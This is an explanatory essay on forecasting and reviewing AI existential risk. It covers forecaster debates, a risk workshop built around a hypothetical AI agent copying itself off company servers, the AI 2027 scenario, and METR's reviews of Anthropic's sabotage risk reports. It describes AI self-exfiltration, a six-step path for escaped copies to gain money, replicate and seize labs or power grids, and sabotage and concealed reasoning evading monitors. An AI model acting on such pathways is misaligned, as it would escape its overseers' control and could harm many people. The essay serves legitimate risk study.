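The expected disagreement is 0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010 = 0.4664, which is 5.35 per cent less than now. With the same weights, the gap in percentage points falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, which is 22.7 less 5.35 per cent.) So the best question that the 22 people found in eight weeks would be expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

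Yael and Blake would converge only if years passed without the testers finding the dangerous abilities, because Yael would then worry less. If the testers did find them, Yael would worry more and the two would end up further apart, since Blake's view would hardly change either way. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake to such a finding. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but gave the finding only a 1 per cent chance.

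Worried members disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer than they had believed. Others would find it reassuring, because it would show that testers were good enough to catch the problem in time. Even so, the question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The next best question was the best crux for only seven pairs.

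### Questions that would push the sides apart

Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the worried group, the question was about five named AI safety researchers. If at least three of them halved their risk estimates, the median worried member's forecast would drop to 6 per cent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their forecasts at all. One explained that if these researchers' arguments had failed to convince now, there was little reason to follow them later. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more.

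Rosenberg and colleagues think this result reflects more than simple loyalty, because members treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that strong new evidence has arrived. The sides disagree about whose change of mind would be such a sign, so a question about the five researchers would widen the gap for the typical pair by about 10 per cent, twice as much as the METR question would narrow it.

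Members also disagreed about whether some events would be good or bad news. The median worried member gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2 per cent. Ten members said that such growth would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as proof that people had kept very powerful AI under control, and others as proof that very powerful AI existed. Debating whether such growth will happen would not resolve the disagreement about its effect on risk.

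Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent until 2030, whether the United States would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether the two American parties would divide over AI. People often argue about these questions, and the answers may matter for other reasons, but they would not have changed these forecasts.

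All these figures depend on people's guesses about how they would react to events that have not happened, and there are signs that they guess badly. When worried members spent ten minutes on the question about two growing AI disasters, their median forecast if it happened was 37 per cent. When they spent an hour on a similar version, it was 17 per cent, so an event that would have raised their forecast now lowered it. Worried members also expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet several lowered them within weeks because politicians had started to pay attention. With only 11 people in each group, the ranking of most cruxes could easily change in another sample. The METR question is a good candidate for testing again, but the 5 per cent is a rough figure.

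### What the two sides disagree about

Eight weeks of debate ruled out several explanations for the gap. Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic thought there was a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median worried member put the chance at 88 per cent. The groups disagreed about how soon afterwards it would have major effects. The median worried member expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

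The sceptics estimated four centuries because they expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and companies and governments to adopt new systems slowly or decide against them. The worried members replied that an AI system could act through people or computer networks without robots, and that AI able to do research would speed up its own development.

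The two groups also disagreed less when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The organisers asked for the chance of at least one of several bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The worried members' median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. But the worried members expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, with a median of 35 per cent by then against the sceptics' 7.6 per cent. The two groups would therefore still give very different advice to a policymaker choosing what to do this decade.

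The two sides also differ in where they start. One worried member, whom the researchers call Teshi, described sceptics as listing the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and worried people as listing the things that must go right for it to survive. Each side then multiplies the probabilities on its list. If extinction needs five things to go wrong, each with a 30 per cent chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If survival needs five things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and the risk is about 67 per cent. Neither calculation looks careless by itself, and the answer depends largely on which list a person writes. The sceptics' summaries left out the claim that survival needs many things to go right, so if the debate failed to get one idea across, it was probably this one.

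Readers of the institute's summary drew opposite lessons from the lack of movement. One argued that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough, particularly as those who believe it may enjoy thinking their own work is vital. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, so worried people need longer arguments whether or not they like them. The first reader's point relies heavily on the superforecasters' record, most of which comes from questions about world politics that resolved within two years.

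The debate was productive in a limited sense. It brought out reasons that one side lacked, and it produced a test, the METR question, whose result most members agreed would bear on the risk. Members voiced many critiques, but few changed their minds because of them, and nobody can yet say whether the forecasts for 2100 improved. If the goal was agreement, the debate failed, but it showed organisers that the next one should spend less time on whether AI will become powerful and more on what happens in the years just after it does.

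### How scientists judge their own collaborations

Disputes between scientists offer a comparison because the two sides can run an experiment together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of these adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said that nobody had, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. One respondent said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider".

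None of the 29 respondents said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own. Five complained that their opponent had not changed their mind enough. The true rate of persuasion may be lower than 34 per cent, because the figure is self-reported and nobody from an abandoned project replied. Nearly all the respondents nevertheless said they would do it again, and most rated the work as better than their other research. They reported few serious conflicts, perhaps partly because neutral arbiters ran some of the projects. One arbiter described pausing meetings when people got angry, and another kept the two sides in separate email threads while they negotiated.

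By this standard, the AI forecasters behaved normally. Fifteen of the 22 revised their forecasts for some reason other than a typing error, though few credited the other side. They also had a harder task than the scientists. Isch and colleagues found that experiments often showed each theory to be right under different conditions, which lets both sides keep some of what they believed, but human extinction by 2100 will either happen or not. The scientists could also collect new data during their project, while the AI forecasters had to wait until 2030 for most of their tests.

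### Short-term forecasts so far

Some of the forecasts can already be checked. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry, reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found a similar pattern. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to the results that AI went on to achieve on standard tests. These misses all reflect the unexpected speed of AI progress, so they count more as one large error than as several separate ones.

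The pattern has continued with newer forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By Todd's account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

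Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. The review is informal, and Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, chose what to include. But the forecasting errors are large, and he acknowledges that several were his own.

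The sceptics' general outlook did better on the economy. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. That fits the sceptics' argument that society is slow to absorb a new technology, even when the technology improves faster than they expected.

Todd's findings bear mainly on the sceptics' claim that 2100 is too soon for AI to threaten humanity. That claim depends on the speed of progress, which the people who made it have mostly misjudged so far. The claims that it is hard to kill everyone and that governments will react to early warnings do not depend on that speed in the same way, so a sceptic who relies mainly on them could accept all of Todd's findings and still give a low estimate of the risk.

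Members of the 2023 study recorded how they would respond to one of these surprises. One of the ten-minute questions concerned AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median worried member 10 per cent. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. If that meets the question's terms, the members' own answers imply that the median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe should be 0.12 per cent and the median worried member's 20 per cent.

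## Planning an AI risk workshop that tests scenarios early

In 2023, the sceptics and worried forecasters argued for eight weeks, which is longer than most teams can spend on a draft risk assessment. Twelve people can do a smaller version with two weeks of part-time preparation and a one-day meeting. They are most likely to change the draft if they see it while its writers can still revise it easily.

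Suppose the safety team at an AI company has drafted an assessment of the AI agents that the company's engineers use every day. In one reassuring scenario, an agent copies itself to a server outside the company, but staff notice, report, understand, contain and fix the problem, and make sure it doesn't happen again. The organiser asks the panel how likely this outcome would be if an agent did copy itself out before the end of 2028.

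| When | What happens | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | The organiser asks about twenty people for a quick estimate and invites twelve who disagree | Experiments on real disagreement, and the 2023 AI debate |
| Days 4–8 | Members fill in a private form with estimates and reasons | Experiments on early influence; the questions are partly judgement |
| Days 9–10 | The organiser sends out all the reasons and a list of the widest disagreements | The panel on AI and cyberattacks; judgement |
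| Days 11–14 | Members look up disputed facts | The reef study, which had no comparison group |
| Meeting, morning | A premortem, then discussion in three groups of four | Experiments on plans and general knowledge; the group size is judgement |
| Meeting, afternoon | The whole panel compares reasons, and members revise alone | Experiments and the reef study |
| Last half hour | Members who still disagree write down why | AI risk panels; the format is judgement |

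Nobody has tested the schedule as a whole, so the order and the timings are a judgement even where experiments support the individual steps.

### Invitations and the private form

The organiser first asks about twenty people to answer the question with a single percentage. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also used private preferences to form groups whose members really disagreed. If the replies run from 15 to 95 per cent, the organiser can invite four people from each end and four from the middle. The twelve should include somebody who has handled real security incidents, somebody who runs the company's monitoring and somebody from outside the AI industry. If all the replies fall between 80 and 95, the organiser should look for a doubter elsewhere, and appoint a critic only if that fails.

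No experiment singles out twelve as the right number, but it leaves room for drop-outs and divides easily into small groups.

On day 4, members receive a form and fill it in alone, since people who see other estimates first tend to drift towards them. It has five parts:

- the chance of the whole scenario, which members write before anything else
- the chance of each of its six steps, assuming that the earlier ones have happened
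- the reasons for these figures, including any fact that the others may not know
- how strong the evidence is for the scenario, how strong it is against, and how much the member simply doesn't know
- a finding that could arrive within a year and would change the member's estimate.

The questions about evidence follow a proposal by Lohn (2026), who argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability can hide how little someone knows. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on the other three faces. An estimate of one in three, the share of stars among the faces you have seen, would hide that range.

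Two panel members may both write 25 per cent, one after weighing a lot of evidence and the other after weighing almost none. A new fact should move the poorly informed member's estimate much further, so the organiser needs to know how much evidence each member has. Lohn supports asking them with an argument rather than an experiment.

### Splitting the scenario into six steps

If each of the six steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening, given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶). At 80 per cent each, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A reader may therefore find every sentence of the draft convincing even though the whole scenario is only about as likely as not.

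The calculation also works backwards. A member who gives the whole scenario 85 per cent must think its six steps average about 97 per cent, because 0.97⁶ is roughly 0.85. The organiser can then ask whether that member believes an engineer who sees strange network traffic on a Friday evening will report it 97 times in 100.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, recommends two checks of this kind. Reviewers ask "what if?" about each assumption and whether everybody in the story is following their incentives. The project's writers found a gap in their own work this way. They had written a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so they added a crash programme to build it earlier in the story. In the company's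 draft, asking about incentives might reveal that the person who has to report the escaped agent is also the person whose product launch would suffer.

An alarming scenario needs the same treatment. Suppose a worried member thinks the escaped agent could cause a catastrophe in these six steps:

1. Nobody shuts down the copy in its first week.
2. It earns or steals enough money to rent more computers.
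3. It makes further copies that cooperate with each other.
4. Governments and companies try to remove them and fail.
5. The copies gain control of something dangerous, such as a laboratory or a power grid.
6. They use it in a way that kills more than a million people.

If each of a scenario's six steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a 1.6 per cent chance. A workshop member who gives the sequence 20 per cent is therefore assuming an average of about 76 per cent per step. If the member cannot defend more than 60 per cent for a typical step, the total falls below 5 per cent.

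The probabilities of the reassuring and alarming scenarios don't add up to 100 per cent, because other outcomes are possible. Staff might notice the copy after a month, or fix the fault and see it return a year later without serious harm. Members should therefore write down what happens next if a step fails. Safety engineers call this event tree analysis. Murray and colleagues describe it alongside fault tree analysis, which starts from a disaster and works back to every combination of causes that could produce it. Using both makes it harder for either side to win the argument by choosing which conditions to list. This was part of the problem in 2023, when sceptics listed what must go wrong and worried members listed what must go right.

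### When splitting makes an estimate too low

A long scenario can look unlikely just because someone has split it into many steps. Critics of this kind of calculation can point to three errors, each of which can affect both reassuring and alarming scenarios.

The steps are often correlated. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining the probabilities in a safety argument often make the questionable assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the company is careful, in which case each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, or careless, in which case each succeeds 65 per cent of the time. A member who doesn't know which it is will give the first step 80 per cent. If the member gives all six steps 80 per cent, the product is 26 per cent. But the true chance that all six succeed is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is 41 per cent.

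The member failed to consider what each success reveals about the company. If staff notice the copy, the company is more likely to be careful, and if they also report it, more likely still. The correct figures for the six steps are 80, 83, 85, 88, 90 and 91 per cent, which multiply to 41 per cent. This is why the form includes the words "assuming that the earlier ones have happened". The organiser can make this instruction harder to skip by asking, before step four, what kind of company would have got this far. For the alarming scenario, they can ask what kind of agent could survive for months and pay its own bills.

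The same outcome may also come about in other ways. An outside researcher might spot the copy before the staff do, or the copy might crash. If the six-step scenario has a 53 per cent chance and half of the remaining cases also end harmlessly, the total chance of a harmless ending is 77 per cent. Members can correct for this by adding a line for "any other way". They should do the same for the alarming scenario, because a catastrophe doesn't have to follow the worried member's six steps either.

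Finally, people may be reluctant to write 99 per cent. If someone writes 90 for six steps that each deserve 99, the combined probability falls from 94 per cent to 53, and splitting the scenario into twelve steps would lower it further. One check is to merge the six steps into two, such as "staff find out in time" and "they deal with it for good". If the answer rises sharply, the first estimate was probably low partly because there were so many steps.

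This is why the form asks for the chance of the whole scenario as well as of each step. If a member estimates the whole scenario at 70 per cent but the chances they gave for the steps multiply to 35 per cent, neither figure is automatically right. The member has to find the error, which could be a step rated too low, a missing route to the outcome or an overestimate of the whole. The organiser should keep both figures, because which one tends to be closer to the truth is a matter of judgement.

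### Listing the widest disagreements

Suppose that by day 9 the organiser has all twelve forms, with these figures for the reassuring scenario:

| Step | Lowest | Median | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 40% | 80% | 95% | 2.4 |
| Reported | 75% | 95% | 99% | 1.3 |
| Understood | 50% | 80% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Contained | 60% | 85% | 95% | 1.6 |
| Fixed | 70% | 90% | 98% | 1.4 |
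| Not repeated | 25% | 75% | 90% | 3.6 |

The total is the product of the estimates for each step, so the last column shows how much each disagreement could change it, as the widest ratios did for the panel on cyberattacks. Disagreement about "not repeated" could change the total most, followed by disagreement about "noticed". The medians multiply to 35 per cent, but they may come from six different people, so the organiser should also multiply each member's figures separately.

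The organiser then works out what kind of disagreement each one is. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorts their premises into four kinds: definitional, factual, causal and moral. It traces disputes about existential risk mainly to causal premises about how far people can design a complex system's behaviour and how far that behaviour emerges unplanned. It finds little disagreement about moral values. The proportions may differ on a forecasting panel, but the four labels help an organiser decide what to do with each item.

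The disagreement about "not repeated" turns out to be definitional. The member who wrote 25 was counting any similar incident at any AI company, and the one who wrote 90 was counting only this company. They settle the wording by email and revise their figures before the meeting. The disagreement about "noticed" is factual. The member who wrote 40 has found out that the company's monitoring software covers agents that handle customers' data but not those in internal tests, and somebody can check this by day 14. The disagreement about "understood" is causal, because members disagree about whether engineers can work out why an agent did something. It deserves the most time at the meeting. The disagreement about "contained" is partly moral, since some members think the company should switch off every agent while it investigates and others think that would be reckless towards its customers. The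 panel can describe this dispute but shouldn't average the members' figures.

Members receive the reasons in full, without names, and can claim their own at the meeting if they want to defend them. This sequence is based on judgement.

### The premortem

The meeting opens with a premortem, a technique for finding weaknesses in a plan. Klein, a decision researcher, described it in a 2007 article. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone then writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

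*The premortem*, a review of the evidence by Collins, describes one of Klein's examples, a military software project. During the premortem, a team member who had been quiet until then said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help but had been reluctant to mention it. The example suggests that a premortem can bring out facts that groups usually leave unmentioned.

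Collins calls the research thin. It began with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The study did not assess whether the reasons were good. Collins points out that Klein's article nevertheless reported the result as a 30 per cent increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons".

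In a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, 178 students judged a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Doing a premortem, which means imagining that the plan had failed, lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Confidence rose after the students suggested improvements, most of all among those who had done the premortem.

Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment is more useful for a workshop because it was based on a historical case with a record of what went wrong. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges who did not know which method a team had used rated its ideas. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and more of the surprising problems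 that the original project had missed.

A later paper, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and made them no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

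Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020, *Premortem*) tested premortems on a plan for dealing with a security breach at a university. In an experiment with 53 students, those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success. In another with 43 students, groups and individuals who did a premortem did not differ significantly, although a study that small could easily have missed a difference.

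Most of these experiments measured confidence, and lower confidence does not necessarily mean better judgement. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence* describes a stricter standard, under which a technique improves calibration if it lowers people's confidence when they are overconfident but not when their confidence is right or too low. None of the premortem studies shows that the method meets this standard for forecasts of AI risk. If a panel is already too worried about the escaped agent, an hour imagining disasters could make its forecast worse.

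The twelve members therefore split into two groups of six. One group imagines that it is 2029, an agent has copied itself out, and people have died. The other imagines that the copy did no damage and that the panel's warnings now look foolish. Everyone writes alone for ten minutes, because working in groups showed no clear advantage, and junior members read out their reasons first so that senior ones don't set the direction. To counter the habit that Gandhi found, each list must include a cause that the company controls and a mistake in the panel's own reasoning. All these changes are judgements, because the experiments tested plans, not forecasts in two directions.

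### Small groups, revision and the record of dissent

For the rest of the morning, three groups of four discuss the same two questions, "noticed" and "understood", in separate rooms. Each group includes members with low, middle and high estimates. Members begin by sharing facts and keep their estimates to themselves, because groups that exchanged preferences first did much worse at finding hidden information. The only person who has handled a real incident visits all three rooms to answer questions.

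After lunch, each group explains its reasons to the whole panel, and the facilitator writes down any fact that a group lacked. At half past three, members fill in the form again, alone. The organiser, who chose the median as the panel's figure before seeing any estimates, publishes it with all twelve estimates. Suppose the median for the whole scenario has fallen from 70 per cent to 55, while one member remains at 20 and another at 90.

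Each of these two spends the last half hour writing a short entry for the record. It gives their estimate, the step where they disagree with the others, their reason, and a finding that would change their mind, with a date by which it could be available. The member at 20 might write that the monitoring gap puts the chance of "noticed" at 40 per cent at most. This member would move to 50 if the safety team ran a drill, planting a harmless copy on an outside server, and the staff found it within a day. The member at 90 might write that the company has contained every fault so far, and would lower the estimate if anybody found a fault that had gone unreported for a month.

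These entries concern one company and the next few months, so tests for them should be easier to find than for the cruxes in the 2023 debate. The safety team can now revise its draft, run the drill and put both entries on the first page, next to the median. The AI 2027 forecast shows why their placement matters.

### AI 2027 before its release

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario in which an American company automates its own programming early in 2027 and builds AI that is far better than any human expert by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the company and its government keep racing against China, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and develops AI that does what people want. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the scenario, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more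 engaging.

The AI Futures Project published its scenario in April 2025 after an unusual amount of review. According to the project's *About Us*, hundreds of people read the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus. More than a dozen role-playing exercises, with hundreds of participants, also informed the scenario, and the forecasting firm FutureSearch made independent estimates. The writers offered 100 dollars for each error readers found and 2,500 dollars for a high-quality alternative scenario.

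The date came partly from a separate forecast. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods used a measure from the testing organisation METR, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. In March 2025 this "time horizon" was 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, and the forecasters estimated it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's middle estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years.

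At 2,000 working hours a year, a horizon of 15 minutes has to double about 16 times to reach 10 years. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, that happens in spring 2031. But Lifland also gave a 45 per cent chance that progress would accelerate, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. In that case the horizon reaches 10 years in spring 2028, before any other adjustment.

### The objections that followed

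Criticism began within days. *Comments on AI 2027*, posted on 11 April, objected to the forecasters' other method, which started from a test of AI research skills and added up the time needed to close the remaining gaps. The critic argued that people are bad at guessing which abilities a task requires, so they keep finding new gaps after closing the old ones.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI, called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". It distinguished the most likely story from the median. Lifland later gave an example in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If some upheaval has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any given month has none, but there is a 52 per cent chance of at least one over two years. Upheavals such as a war or firm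 regulation would often cause delay, so MIRI put the most likely story at the end of 2027 but the median around 2030 or 2031.

The most damaging objections concerned the accelerating curve. Lifland credits Peter Johnson with first pointing out problems in the timeline model, before a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a longer critique. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month or a million years, and whether AI could handle 15-minute tasks in 2025 or only one-second ones. The forecasters gave ranges for most of their other figures but fixed the speed-up at 10 per cent.

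Lifland revised the model in May 2025, which moved his median from 2027 to 2029 with one method and from 2028 to 2030 with the other. He told AXRP that titotal had made good points, which led to further changes, but had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He still expects acceleration because he thinks AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. He now puts its probability at about 90 per cent, with a wide range for how strong it will be. The project paid titotal a $500 bounty.

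In December 2025, the forecasters disclosed another error. Their model estimated how much AI would speed up its own development. They had meant to grow only the part of the rate above normal, but the code grew the whole rate. In their example, AI progresses at 1.1 times the normal rate today and 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the figure should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. The mistake had made the model's median date about nine months earlier. They also added a statement that the forecast relied substantially on "intuitive judgment".

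### Could an earlier round have found them?

A workshop could probably have found the problem with the curve, but only in the last weeks before release, because the curve extended a trend from a METR report of March 2025. The forecasters knew that people disagreed about the curve's shape. Lifland told AXRP that he had thought progress probably should accelerate, but saw that others disagreed and gave the two views similar weight. If the workshop had ranked choices by their effect on the result, this one would have come near the top because it changed the result by three years. Any member could then have used a calculator to try an absurd requirement, such as a million years, and seen that the date hardly moved.

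It is less certain that the writers would have acted on this. They wrote their first draft in early 2024 and set its dates close to Kokotajlo's median at the time, but the detailed timeline forecast came near the end of the project. By then, Lifland said, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been so much work that they made few changes. Hundreds of readers can't help much if the part they object to has already shaped everything else, which is the best argument in this case for testing a scenario's main dates before writing the scenes that depend on them. In early 2024, that would have meant questioning the reasons behind Kokotajlo's median, since the curve did not exist yet.

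The role-playing exercises were no substitute. The AI Futures Project describes them as four-hour sessions in which 8 to 14 players act out events that begin in April 2027, when a company has just built a superhuman coder. Players may learn a great deal about what governments would do next, but they have to accept the disputed date to play.

An early round might also have revealed that the writers were answering different questions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague admitted that they had never been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their published material implied that the forecasts did, but some of them had assumed the opposite. Asking each of them to state the question in their own words on a private form could have revealed this quickly.

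Discussion would probably not have uncovered the error in the code, because everyone would have been discussing results that the program had already distorted. Somebody had to compare the formula with the code, or work out one halfway value by hand and notice that the program gave a different one. Organizers can assign that job during the two weeks of preparation, but only if the model exists by then.

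The forecast's summary table shows that FutureSearch's forecasters gave a later overall median, 2033, than Lifland (2030) or Jurkovic (2028). In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters explained that they had added about a year to their model's date because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not make superhuman coders their priority. A premortem produces reasons of this kind, but they all concern factors outside the model, and the errors were in the model's curve and code. Although the table showed the disagreement, the scenario's name gave a single year, and Lifland thinks the name helped to make people focus on the date more than the writers had expected.

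Finding the errors sooner would have improved the reasoning but might not have made the forecast more accurate. The corrections moved the dates later, and evidence from 2026 has since moved them earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By mid-2026, the project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than the corrected models' median and far earlier than FutureSearch expected.

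## Outside review of written AI risk assessments

Critics of AI 2027 could check its forecast because the writers had published the model behind it. An AI company's assessment of its own systems is harder to check, since much of the evidence consists of internal test results, training records and staff opinions. Some companies therefore let an outside organisation read the assessment, examine the evidence and publish a judgement.

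An outside reviewer starts from a weaker position than a panel member, whose estimate counts towards the final figure. The people who wrote the risk assessment have already committed themselves to a conclusion, and the company has often released the model. A reviewer who disagrees can only try to persuade the writers or tell the public. The reviewer's influence depends on how much they see, whether they see it while the writers are still revising, and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

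### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried out this kind of review in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise as practice for the full written case that company policy will require once its models pass a certain level of ability. They assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4, which was already in public use.

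They based the conclusion on three general claims: that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it probably had no stable dangerous goals. They then explained why they thought each of nine routes to a catastrophe, such as sabotage of safety research, was unlikely.

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a testing organisation, reviewed the work. The Anthropic team's members fall somewhere between appointed critics and authentic dissenters, since the company employs them to look for flaws that they may also believe are real. METR featured in the best shared crux of the 2023 debate.

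METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, including the passages it planned to cut from the public version. The team could question staff in a shared chat channel. Soon afterwards it received a draft of the internal review and permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

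METR then listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had withheld anything researchers would consider essential. METR wanted employees to be able to read the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check, but the method is sound because, as when panels collect private first estimates, people answer before seeing what others have said.

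The most useful exchange concerned the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which people and monitoring programs read for signs of trouble. This text is weaker evidence if training has rewarded reasoning that merely looks harmless. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, staff investigated further and found that it might not have been negligible, and the authors revised parts of the report. As in a hidden profile, the company already had the information, and it came out because METR asked for more than a short answer.

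METR graded its objections as minor if they were very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if they cast real doubt on a claim but left the conclusion standing, and critical if they would probably have overturned it. It found no critical issues. It did think Anthropic was too confident both that the model had not recognised its safety tests as tests and that a model with bad motives would have revealed them in its written reasoning. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

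An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR added some new issues between the two versions, so the difference of 11 is not the number that Anthropic resolved.

Anthropic published the report and both reviews on 28 October. Bowman and colleagues say the process led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported changes to training that make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They did not accept every objection and thought more time would have settled some disputes, but chose to publish without waiting for agreement. Both reviewers endorsed the stated level of risk, so their objections did not change the report's conclusion. Nobody can score that conclusion for accuracy, partly because it gives the risk as "very low" rather than as a number.

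### Right for other reasons

METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in early 2026. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

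Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected to several parts of this:

- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each believed 45 per cent would have produced the same result as sixteen who believed 0.1 per cent.
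- The survey's title and wording told employees that the company was trying to rule the ability out.
- Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no".

Following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result even if everybody behaved honestly. Suppose all five people who gave worrying answers had misread the question, as had two of the 11 who gave reassuring ones, and all seven would switch once corrected. Checking only the five would leave no worrying answers, while checking everyone would leave two. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

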